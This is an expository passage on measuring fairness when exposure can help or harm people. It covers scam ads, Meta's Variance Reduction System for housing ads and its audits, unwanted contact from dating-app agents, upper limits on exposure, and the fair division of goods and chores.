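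In Ali and colleagues' panel, opportunity advertisements made up 4.5 percent of what the reference group saw, and 3.8 percentage points more of what Black participants saw. This does not mean that Black participants were shown better opportunities, because the category combines degree programmes, temporary work and homes for sale. A person could see twice as many job advertisements as someone else and still see fewer good jobs. Counting advertisements by category cannot reveal this unless someone also judges their value.

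### Replacing good jobs with scams

The JME metrics have the same limitation. On site 5 in the earlier example, men see only the two high-paid jobs and women only the two low-paid ones, which gives a GG-F of 0.0625. If the two high-paid jobs were scams but the exposures, targets and groups stayed the same, all six scores would also stay the same, because they depend on nothing else.

With the scams, men are worse off instead of women. An evaluator who responds to the high GG-F by showing everyone the same mixture of jobs would improve women's opportunities in the original case, but would expose women to fraud in the case with the scams.

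A scam suits nobody and should never have the same target as a real job, but the evaluator has to know which jobs are scams to set different targets. The relevance labels that Wu and colleagues use to set targets would not help if they came from clicks, because scams and clickbait are designed to attract clicks and can look highly relevant.

### Setting the target to zero

If moderators have identified the scams and the evaluator sets their target exposure to zero, each user group's gap equals its exposure to them. The scams' part of GG-F is then the average of the squared exposures.

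Take 1,000 younger and 1,000 older users, and one scam that each user has at most one chance to see. If exposure is 0.1 for the younger group and 0.3 for the older one, the score is (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05. Very different situations give the same score:

| Exposure of younger users | Exposure of older users | Expected number who see the scam | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.316 | 316 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 400 | 0.05 |
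| 0.224 | 0.224 | 447 | 0.05 |

This happens because the score combines the amount of harm with its inequality. With two groups, it equals the square of their average exposure plus the square of half the difference between their exposures. In the middle row, that is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. A site can therefore offset an increase in harm in its score by spreading the harm more evenly.

It can improve its score by exposing more people. If both groups have an exposure of 0.22, the score falls to 0.0484, although 440 people see the scam instead of 400. The older users are better off, but the younger ones see it more than twice as often as before.

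A measure of inequality alone would be worse. The site could get a perfect result by raising the younger users' exposure from 0.1 to 0.3, even though 600 people would then see the scam and the older users would be no better off. The zero target at least penalises this change, because its score rises to 0.09.

The evaluator can avoid both problems by reporting the amount and the difference separately, and by rejecting any change that increases a group's exposure to the scam. Reducing the older users' exposure to 0.1 would pass this test, and only 200 people would then see the scam. The site has to divide a limited number of top places among good jobs, but it doesn't have to show scams to anyone and can fill their places with something else.

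### When only some viewers are vulnerable

A target of zero makes sense for fraud, which is bad for everyone, but it is harder to justify for an advertisement that is harmless to most people and dangerous to a few. Ali and colleagues cite a study by Gak, Olojo and Salehi, which found that targeted weight-loss advertisements had harmful emotional and physical effects on people with a history of dieting, eating disorders or unhealthy body stigmatisation.

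Comparisons by age, gender or race can miss this harm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 women on a site have had an eating disorder, and the site shows a weight-loss advertisement to 200 of the 1,000. If it picks the 200 at random, about 10 of the vulnerable women will see the advertisement. If it picks the women most likely to click, it might reach 40 of the 50. In both cases 20% of the women see the advertisement, so a comparison with men gives the same result.

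Facebook's tools make such concentration possible. With a "lookalike audience", an advertiser supplies a list of people, such as past customers, and Facebook finds others who resemble them. Up to a quarter of the panel's non-financial sensitive advertisements, such as those for weight loss and gambling, used this tool. Ali and colleagues did not measure how many of these advertisements reached people with an addiction or an eating disorder.

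An evaluator could treat vulnerable people as a separate group, but would have to know who they are. Many users would not want a platform to keep a list of people with eating disorders, even to protect them. But Facebook already let advertisers target inferred interests such as "Fibromyalgia awareness", so a platform without such a list may still have information about users' health.

Limits on total use do not require identifying anyone. In August 2026, Meta announced an agreement with a bipartisan group of state attorneys general in *An Open Letter to TikTok and YouTube* (2026). *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company will pay 51 jurisdictions a total of $17.1 billion. The agreement also requires Meta to limit teenagers to two hours a day and hide like counts from them by default.

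A time limit reduces how much harmful material a user sees, but not its share of the user's feed. Suppose two teenagers each spend three hours a day on Instagram, and 5 percent of the posts shown to one and 15 percent of those shown to the other encourage extreme dieting. A two-hour limit cuts the number of such posts by a third for both, but the second teenager still sees three times as many as the first. The limit does not protect a teenager who already spends less than two hours a day.

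### How Meta's Variance Reduction System works

The best-documented attempt to change who sees what on a large platform concerns housing advertisements. In June 2022, the US government accused Meta of discriminating by race, sex and other protected characteristics in how it delivered these ads. The parties settled within a week. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, then the legal maximum, and agreed to develop the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

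VRS compares the people who see an advertisement with the people who were eligible to see it. It works in four steps:

1. Take everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has recently seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms. Calculate each group's share of all the advertisement views these people had in the last 30 days. This is the eligible ratio.
2. Calculate each group's share of the views of this particular advertisement. This is the delivery ratio.
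3. Add up the absolute differences between the two ratios over all groups and halve the sum. The settlement calls the result the variance, though it is not a variance in the statistical sense.
4. Raise or lower the advertiser's bids to bring the delivery ratio closer to the eligible ratio.

If women and men each have an eligible ratio of 50 percent, but women get 60 percent of the views, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. To remove the difference, one view in ten would have to move from women to men. Meta uses the gender people state in their profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

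The fourth step works through Meta's auction. Each advertisement that could fill a place gets a total value:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is the probability that this user will take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Say a housing advertisement has a bid of 10, an action rate of 0.02 and a quality score of 0.05 for a particular man. Its total value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25, and it loses to a rival with 0.30. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.3, the total value rises to 0.31 and the housing advertisement wins.

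A machine-learning model raises or lowers the bid based on the latest measurement of variance and a numerical summary of the user, but it does not receive the user's race or gender directly.

The eligible ratio is like the population baseline, except that the advertiser chooses the population. If an advertiser targets a mostly white area, VRS steers delivery toward a mostly white audience. People who see many advertisements also count for more than people who rarely visit the site.

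### What Meta had to achieve

The settlement sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing advertisements with a variance of at most 10 percent or at most 5 percent. The consulting firm Guidehouse checks the results. The table compares the first reporting period with May to August 2024 for advertisements with more than 1,000 views. The earlier figures come from Guidehouse's first report, and the later ones from its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

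| Measure | First target | First result | Later target | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta exceeded every target in both periods, and in 2024 it also met the separate targets for advertisements with at least 300 views. But the variance by race was above 10 percent for 14.5 percent of the larger advertisements.

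These results rely on totals supplied by Meta, which proposed Guidehouse and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse tested the calculations on artificial data and recomputed the results from Meta's totals, but it does not run advertisements of its own. It found that coverage depended on the cut-off for assigning people to a race, and that some views were missing from the calculation. It considered the cut-off reasonable and the missing views too few to affect compliance.

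Imana and colleagues also object to the targets themselves, because the variance is calculated from views instead of people. If 100 men each see an advertisement once and one woman sees it 100 times, the delivery ratio is 50 percent for each gender, although 100 men and only one woman have learned about the home.

Coverage also gives every advertisement above the minimum size the same weight, whether it has a few thousand views or a million. Up to 19 percent of the larger advertisements may exceed the 10 percent threshold for race. Imana and colleagues examined nearly 33,000 political advertisements and found that the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all views. If housing advertisements are similar, Meta could meet the target while leaving most views uncorrected. The settlement would permit this, but there is no evidence that Meta has done it.

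### Testing the system from outside

To test what VRS does in practice, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, with VRS switched on for one advertisement in each pair. They switched it on by declaring that advertisement as housing. The advertisements actually promoted a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, because leaving a real housing advertisement undeclared would have broken Meta's rules.

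Without VRS, the variance by race was above 10 percent in all 18 tests. With VRS, it was below 10 percent in all of them and below 5 percent in 15. The variance by gender was already below 5 percent in 15 of 18 tests without VRS, so VRS may explain little of Meta's high coverage for gender.

Imana and colleagues did not know Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average audience of the advertisements with VRS. The audiences of those advertisements would therefore centre on the estimate even if it was wrong. The tests show convincingly that VRS makes audiences more alike, but they cannot confirm that the audiences match the correct baseline.

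VRS also reduced the number of people reached by 9.8 percent on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12 percent. The hair product advertisement ordinarily went mostly to Black users and women. In four of the six tests that compared groups for this advertisement, both groups saw it less with VRS than without it. This is levelling down, in which a system reduces inequality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

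The loss was avoidable. Imana and colleagues split a $20 budget equally between four separate campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of tests, the split campaigns reached more people in each group than one $20 campaign with VRS. Most advertisers do not know their audience's race, but Meta could split the budget for them using the estimates of race it already makes.

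Levelling down would be welcome if the advertisement were a scam, because fewer people would see it. But VRS, like GG-F, does not distinguish between good and bad offers. If a fraudster's housing advertisement for a non-existent flat gets past moderation, VRS will try to spread it across the eligible groups. Users who lose money may struggle to hold the platform responsible. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit over fraudsters' advertisements on Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026).

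### Beyond housing and after the settlement

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (July 2023) reported the first successful verification and plans to extend VRS. Meta later voluntarily applied VRS to employment and credit advertisements, which the settlement's thresholds do not cover.

Imana and colleagues tested this extension with the hair product advertisement on three audiences. Without VRS, 60 to 65 percent of the advertisement's views went to Black users. When they declared it as a housing advertisement, the share fell to about 43 or 44 percent, close to their estimate of the eligible ratio. When they declared it as an employment or credit advertisement, the share was still 55 to 60 percent. The difference suggests that Meta applied VRS less strictly where it had no legal target to meet, although a test of one advertisement cannot show how VRS treats all job advertisements.

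The legal targets for housing also had an end date. In January 2023, the Justice Department announced that court oversight would run through 27 June 2026. On 26 June, Meta's advertising help page still listed housing, employment and financial services as special categories, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to such pages. The listing does not show whether VRS was still correcting the delivery of these ads in late 2026, or how strictly. If Meta now treats housing as it treated employment and credit in the 2025 tests, much of the improvement for housing may disappear.

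## Fairness when exposure can be wanted or unwanted

The same attention can be good for one person and bad for another. Suppose a dating app lets users send out a software agent that writes messages and holds conversations for them. Some recipients will enjoy the conversation, and others will find it intrusive. A target of zero exposure, which makes sense for scams, would keep the agent away from people who want to hear from it, while a guaranteed minimum would force it on people who do not.

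Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Exposure*, propose a way to measure fairness when exposure can be wanted or unwanted. Impact-based methods already allow a view to be worth more to one item than to another, but they don't allow it to have negative value. In *Signed Exposure*, a contact counts as a benefit if the person is willing to receive it and as a burden otherwise. Exposure here means being contacted, not being shown in a ranking, and position plays no part because the system either contacts a person or doesn't.

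### Contact, burden and yield

Each person has a willingness between 0 and 1, which is the probability that they would welcome a contact. The system contacts a fixed share of all users and has to choose whom. Four quantities describe the result:

- **Contact rate:** the share of a group that the system contacts.
- **Burden per contact:** 1 minus the average willingness of the group members it contacts.
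- **Burden per head:** the contact rate multiplied by the burden per contact.
- **Yield:** the share of all contacts, across both groups, that people welcome.

If the system contacts 10 percent of a group and the people contacted have an average willingness of 0.8, the burden per contact is 0.2. The burden per head is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or two unwanted contacts for every 100 members. Two groups have exposure parity when their contact rates are equal and burden parity when their burdens per head are equal.

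### Why the two kinds of equality conflict

The argument has four steps:

1. To get the most welcome contacts from a given number of messages to a group, the system starts with the most willing member and works down.
2. If both groups have the same contact rate, their burdens per head are equal only if the people contacted in each group are equally willing on average.
3. Suppose the most willing 10 percent of group A are less willing than the most willing 10 percent of group B, and the same is true at every other percentage. At equal contact rates, A then bears the larger burden.
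4. Every further contact adds to a group's burden, unless the person is certain to welcome it. To make the burdens equal, the system therefore has to contact fewer people in A and more in B, which makes the contact rates unequal.

Both kinds of equality can hold together only if the contacted members of the two groups happen to be equally willing.

In a hypothetical example, two groups have 10,000 people each, and a system contacts 10 percent of the combined population, or 2,000 people. Willingness is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9 in group A and between 0 and 1 in group B.

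| Policy | Contacts in A | Contacts in B | Unwanted in A | Unwanted in B | Welcome in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal contact | 1,000 | 1,000 | 145 | 50 | 1,805 |
| Equal burden | 674 | 1,326 | 88 | 88 | 1,824 |
| Most welcome contacts | 526 | 1,474 | 65 | 109 | 1,826 |

With equal contact, the people contacted in group A have a willingness between 0.81 and 0.9, which averages 0.855, so 14.5 percent of their contacts are unwanted. In group B the average is 0.95 and 5 percent are unwanted, so unwanted contacts are 2.9 times as common in A.

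Let a and b be the contact rates in groups A and B, which must add up to 0.2. The burden per head is a × (0.1 + 0.45a) in group A and b²/2 in group B. Setting these burdens equal gives a = 0.067 and b = 0.133, so A's contact rate is about 0.51 times B's. To get the most welcome contacts, the system instead contacts everyone with a willingness above 0.853, regardless of group, and A's contact rate is about 0.36 times B's.

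The three policies yield almost the same number of welcome contacts. Moving from the last policy to equal contact shifts 474 contacts from B to A, but only 21 fewer are welcome because the people who gain contacts are almost as willing as those who lose them. Leshchikova and colleagues prove that the loss from a small shift depends only on this difference in willingness at the cut-off, not on the groups' averages. Welcome contacts fall by about 1 percent, but recipients get 12 percent more unwanted contacts, 195 instead of 174.

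Burden parity also has a drawback, because it can equalize unwanted contacts by increasing them for the group that had fewer. Group A had fewer than B under the policy that ignores the groups, so burden parity gives A 23 more, and its members could reasonably object. The proposal to balance arrest advertisements had the same flaw, since showing more of them beside white names could satisfy it.

The conflict also depends on the first step, in which the system contacts the most willing people in each group. A system could satisfy both kinds of equality by contacting 1,000 people in each group but choosing members of B with a willingness between 0.805 and 0.905 instead of the most willing. Each group would then get 145 unwanted contacts. This is levelling down, and Leshchikova and colleagues limit their proof to systems that avoid it.

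They also show that the conflict doesn't depend on treating benefit and burden as exact opposites. The expected value of a contact can be written more generally as

(willingness × benefit if welcome) − ((1 − willingness) × harm if unwelcome).

If the two groups are equally willing to be contacted but an unwanted message harms members of A twice as much, equal contact puts twice the burden on A.

### What dating app users said

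The same four researchers applied these definitions to a survey described in their separate paper, *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026). The dating platform Fledge.Love recruited respondents from its users through an in-app prompt in November and December 2025. The survey showed them pictures of an agent that messages a user's matches, and asked how they would feel about using one and about hearing from someone else's. A statistical model then estimated the probability that each of 2,499 users would give the most welcoming answer, that they would engage in conversation with the agent.

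Women were less willing than men to hear from an agent, by 0.30 standard deviations on the model's scale. The second and third columns of the table show women's resulting contact rate as a multiple of men's when a system contacts a given share of all users.

| Share contacted | Contact ratio for most welcome contacts | Contact ratio for equal burden | Women's burden relative to men's at equal contact | Loss of yield from equal contact |
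|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 2.3% |
| 25% | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.29 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.2% |

The conflict is sharpest when the system contacts few people. When it contacts 2 percent, equal contact gives women 2.11 times the burden of men. Leshchikova and colleagues resampled the answers 300 times, and the 90 percent intervals excluded equality at every contact share they tested. They conclude that the important choice is between two kinds of fairness, since neither reduces yield much.

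That conclusion assumes that the system will contact a fixed number of people. According to the survey paper, even the most receptive tenth of users would fully engage with an agent only about 65 percent of the time. If an unwanted message does twice as much harm as a welcome one does good, the average value of contacting them is 0.65 − 2 × 0.35 = −0.05. Contacting fewer people would then be better, but comparing the two groups would not show this.

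The figures describe what people said, not what they did. Respondents were also asked about an agent that "responded" to them, whereas the model concerns conversations they did not start, which might be less welcome. The figures count people who said they might engage as unwilling, although giving that answer half credit produced a similar burden ratio of 1.74 at equal contact. The respondents volunteered on a single platform, and the data record gender only as female or male and age only in broad bands. Two authors work for a company, Fleamily, and the platform designed the survey for product research. The data and code are public, so others can at least check the calculations.

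### How inaccurate scores add to the burden

A real system has to estimate willingness, and its estimates may be less accurate for one group. That group can then get contacts that are both more frequent and less welcome.

Suppose each of two groups has 100 keen people with a willingness of 0.9 and 900 reluctant people with a willingness of 0.3. The system contacts everyone it classifies as keen. In group B it makes no mistakes, so it contacts 100 people, and 10 of the contacts are unwanted. In group A it misclassifies a tenth of the keen people and a tenth of the reluctant people, so it contacts 90 of each, and 9 + 63 = 72 of the contacts are unwanted. An auditor who counts every contact as a benefit would find that group A does 80 percent better than group B, even though group A receives more than seven times as many unwanted contacts.

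Emelianov, Gast and colleagues had found the first half of this effect in earlier work on hiring and university admissions, *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020). They considered two groups of equally good candidates, one with less accurate scores. If a selector takes fewer than half of all candidates, that group gets more than its share of places, because a high cut-off favours people whose scores are too high by luck. Requiring equal selection rates then raises the average quality of those selected. On the dating app, the group with less accurate scores gets extra messages that many of its members do not want, rather than the extra jobs it would get in hiring.

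Leshchikova and colleagues simulated this using figures from the survey, with 10 percent of users contacted. When they doubled the error in women's scores, women's contact rate rose from 62 to 90 percent of men's, which looks like progress towards equal contact. But women's burden per head rose from 0.73 to 1.61 times men's. The doubling was hypothetical, as the actual errors were almost the same for women and men, though they were 7.5 percent larger for people who answered in English than for those who answered in Russian.

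There is also a proof, but it assumes that even the least willing person contacted is more likely than not to welcome the message. Leshchikova and colleagues state that their figures meet this condition, but the survey's estimates put the willingness of the person at the 10 percent cut-off somewhat below one half. The simulation does not need the condition, so it is better evidence for this case.

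Adjusting the scores does not solve the problem. If the system rescales everyone's score in the same way, the ranking and the people selected stay the same. If it pulls uncertain scores towards the group's average, a standard statistical correction, the group with less accurate scores gets too few contacts instead of too many. Separate cut-offs for each group can restore the right contact rates, but they don't help the system identify which members of a group are willing.

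### Learning by contacting people

A system could improve its estimates by contacting people and recording their responses. Leshchikova and colleagues simulated 250 rounds of this, contacting 10 percent of the surveyed users in each round and treating the survey's estimates as the truth. One version of the system used the responses to estimate how much less often it had to contact women than men to equalise the burden. The estimate settled at 0.710 times the rate for men, close to the correct value of 0.706.

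Over the whole run, women's burden was 1.03 times men's. Every learning system misses some welcome contacts while learning who is willing, and this version missed 2.3 percent more than one with no fairness rule. In a version that equalised contact rates, women's burden was 1.47 times men's.

The simulation shows that a system can learn to equalise the burden, but the learning process also burdens users. If the system messages 10 percent of users each round, the average user receives 25 messages over 250 rounds. The system also sends some messages at random to keep learning about everyone, including people who almost certainly do not want them. The simulation assumes that nobody's willingness changes as a result, but a real user might tolerate the first message and leave the app after the tenth.

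### Consent before fairness

People can avoid this experiment if the platform lets them refuse. Leshchikova and colleagues treat refusal as a limit that comes before any fairness goal, so their method applies only to people the platform may contact but whose wishes it does not know.

When people can refuse exposure, an auditor should compare contact rates among those who have not refused. Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 people, and 3,000 in A and 1,000 in B refuse all contact from agents. If the system contacts 10 percent of the others in each group, it reaches 700 people in A and 900 in B. A appears under-exposed when the whole groups are compared, but the difference comes entirely from members' own choices. To close the gap, the system would have to contact more people in A who had merely not refused.

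The default setting also matters, because an opt-out protects only people who find it, possibly after the first unwanted message. An opt-in protects everyone but excludes people who would have liked the contact and never saw the setting. Both work only if agents identify themselves, since people can't turn down an agent they believe is a person.

The survey paper compares two other rules. Under the first, people may send out an agent only if they would be willing to talk to someone else's. This would exclude 65 percent of likely senders and cut the number of successful contacts by more than half. The remaining contacts would be no more welcome, because recipients would still be chosen at random, and only 12 percent of messages would lead to full engagement. Under the second rule, the platform would send agents only to the most receptive quarter of users, and 39 percent of messages would lead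 to full engagement. Most messages would still not be clearly welcome, so a high receptiveness score is a poor substitute for the recipient's permission.

### Upper limits on exposure

Some people want attention, but not an unlimited amount. A guaranteed minimum cannot help them, but a maximum might. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, allow both. For each type of item, and for each number of places k, an evaluator sets a lower limit L and an upper limit U:

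L ≤ number of items of this type in the top k places ≤ U.

The system then looks for the most useful ranking that respects all the limits. Celis and colleagues introduced the upper limits to stop one type of content from dominating a list, but the limits can also protect people from unwanted attention if the types distinguish wanted from unwanted portrayals. For the image search about construction workers, an evaluator could require at least 20 realistic pictures of women in the top 100 and allow no caricatures.

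A computer can quickly find the best ranking within the limits if each picture belongs to only one type. If pictures can belong to three or more types at once, such as a gender, an age group and a style of portrayal, even checking whether any ranking satisfies all the limits is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

The Japanese dating service CoupLink has tested an upper limit on exposure with real users. Men mostly send "likes" to women the app recommends, and a woman who returns a like can exchange messages with the man. *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) calls such a match a date. The app used to recommend the women most likely to produce a date, so a few very responsive women received a large share of the attention. The new method stopped recommending a woman once her expected number of dates reached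 1.5 a day.

Sekiya and colleagues assume that a woman with several dates on one day will pursue only one of them. If she can expect μ dates, the expected number she pursues is the probability that at least one occurs, 1 − e^(−μ), which is 0.78 when μ is 1.5 and 0.99 when μ is 5. More than tripling her expected dates therefore adds little, and most of the extra men are competing with one another. In simulations, the limit reduced the number of dates by about a fifth compared with the existing system but raised the number that women would pursue by 7 percent.

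The field trial ran for two weeks in January 2026 in the region around Tokyo, with two other regions for comparison. Likes increased, but the probability that a woman got a date hardly changed, and the messaging results worsened. When Sekiya and colleagues excluded the 0.1 percent of cases in which a woman received the most attention on a given day, they found more dates of the kind that women would pursue and a higher probability of getting one. They argue that the excluded women rarely exchanged messages anyway. They regard their significance tests as only suggestive because the trial covered so few regions.

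The trial supports upper limits as a way to spread attention, at least for most users. It provides little evidence on whether limits relieve people of unwanted attention, because the cases left out are those with the most attention, and nobody asked these women whether they wanted fewer likes. A uniform limit also ignores individual wishes, since it takes attention away from people who enjoy being popular and still lets people who want none receive it up to the limit.

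### Dividing goods and bads

Economists have a general theory of dividing things that some people want and others do not. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) extends one of the best-known division methods to such things. For goods, everyone gets the same budget of pretend money and buys the bundle they like best, at prices that make demand match supply. For bads, such as chores, the prices and the budget are negative, so everyone has to take on chores with the same total price.

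The basic guarantees still hold when items can be unwanted: nobody prefers another person's share, everyone does at least as well as with an equal part of every item, and no other division would help one person without hurting another. But when each person values a share as the sum of the values of its items, several further guarantees that hold for wanted items fail.

For goods, the method gives each person one definite level of benefit. Suppose instead that two moderators have to review three batches of disturbing videos and can divide each batch between them. If the first moderator rates the burden of the batches at 1, 3 and 1, and the second rates it at 2, 1 and 1, the method has four solutions.

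| First moderator's share | First moderator's burden | Second moderator's burden |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Batch 1 and half of batch 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Batches 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Batches 1 and 3 and a sixth of batch 2 | 2.5 | 0.83 |

Neither moderator prefers the other's share in any of these solutions, yet the first moderator's burden ranges from 1 to 2.5. With more people and items, the number of solutions can grow exponentially. Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest choosing the solution with the largest product of burdens, which here is the equal one, but they give no moral argument for this choice.

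For goods, a small change in what people want leads to only a small change in what they get. With at least four people and two bads, no rule that always picks a single efficient and envy-free outcome can avoid sudden jumps in what people get.

When the supply of a good that everyone likes grows, the method for goods leaves nobody worse off. Surprisingly, someone can end up worse off when a bad shrinks, as in this example with two moderators and two batches. The first moderator rates the burden of the batches at 1 and 4, and the second rates them at 4 and 1. Each reviews the batch they mind less and has a burden of 1.

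If eight ninths of batch 1 is removed, an equal share of everything would cost the second moderator only ½ × (4/9 + 1) = 0.722, so the guarantee above no longer allows that moderator to be given all of batch 2. At least 0.278 of it must go to the first moderator, who minds it four times as much. The first moderator's burden rises to at least 0.278 × 4 = 1.11, although there is less to review. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that every efficient rule with a single outcome has this problem if it guarantees everyone at least the value of an equal share.

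Being spared a chore is like receiving a good, except that nobody can be spared the same chore twice. If ten people divide one chore, there are nine exemptions to hand out, but each person can use at most one. Because of this extra limit, the guarantees for goods do not carry over to bads. The limit also affects computation. *Competitive Allocation of a Mixed Manna* (2020) reports fast methods for goods when values add up, but proves that the version with only bads is hard in general.

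Messages and places in a list cannot be split, so in many cases envy cannot be eliminated entirely. FairRec uses a weaker standard, under which removing one item must end any envy. This standard can still be met when some items are wanted and others unwanted, if the removed item may also be an unwanted one from the envious person's own share. In *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness for Mixed Goods and Chores*, Aziz, Bu and colleagues (2026) prove that a lottery can be free of envy before the draw and meet this weaker standard whatever the result.

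Stronger promises fail or remain uncertain:

- **Efficiency:** Researchers have proved that the weaker standard is compatible with efficiency for goods alone and for bads alone. For mixtures, the question was still open in September 2026, according to *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (2026).
- **A minimum share:** Imagine that a person divides the items into bundles and then gets the worst one. For mixtures, no rule can guarantee everyone even a fixed fraction of what they could secure in this way.
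- **No envy after removing any item:** This stricter standard requires envy to end whichever item one removes. He and Tao (2026), in *EFX for Additive Chores*, show that it can be impossible when four or more people divide bads. For goods, *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (2026) still listed the question as open in October 2026.

These results matter most when somebody has to bear the burden, as with the moderators. A platform does not have to send unwanted messages. If it knows which contacts people do not want and can drop them, only goods are left to divide, and the stronger guarantees return. *Signed Exposure* fixes the number of contacts, which removes this option and makes unwanted messages a chore that someone must take on. A platform that wants to be fair should therefore ask whether it needs to send that many messages before it decides how to share out the unwanted ones.

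### Who decides whether contact is welcome

Each of these methods needs someone to judge whether a contact is a benefit or a burden, and senders judge this poorly. In the dating survey, 41 percent of respondents were more positive about using their own agent than about hearing from someone else's, while 2 percent felt the opposite.

Attention can be unwanted even when it is meant to help. *Ethics and Efficacy of Unsolicited Anti-Trafficking SMS Outreach* (2022) is based on interviews with sex workers and with organisations that send them unrequested text messages. Some representatives of these organisations wrote first because they were afraid of missing people who needed help, and this fear sometimes led them to persist after a person had said they didn't need any. A few of the workers were grateful for offers of support or would have been, while others worried about their privacy and the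 harm that an unwanted message could do. All the organisations had more success when people came to them, for example through a hotline open day and night.

The recipient is the obvious person to decide whether exposure is wanted. A platform that would rather guess than ask will get little help from demographic data. When Leshchikova and colleagues tried to identify the users who would fully engage with an agent, predictions based on data such as age, gender and experience on the platform were only slightly better than chance. Predictions based on the answers to two related questions were much better, and a model that used all the other answers was slightly better again. Of the quarter of users this model ranked most receptive, 38 percent gave the most welcoming answer, compared with none in the lowest quarter.

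A platform can therefore learn a lot about people from a few questions, without tracking their behavior. But the most receptive users tended to be those who were upset that their matches had led nowhere, so a company could misuse the scores to aim agents at unhappy people, which Leshchikova and colleagues warn against. A setting that only allows or blocks agents reveals less about a person than a score does and is easier to correct.

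People may welcome exposure that harms them, as a woman with an eating disorder may welcome a weight-loss advertisement. A single setting is also too crude for someone like the nurse, who wants employers to find her but doesn't want to appear in searches for "depression". She would need a separate setting for each purpose, and the more precisely she described what she wanted to hide from strangers, the more she would reveal to the platform.
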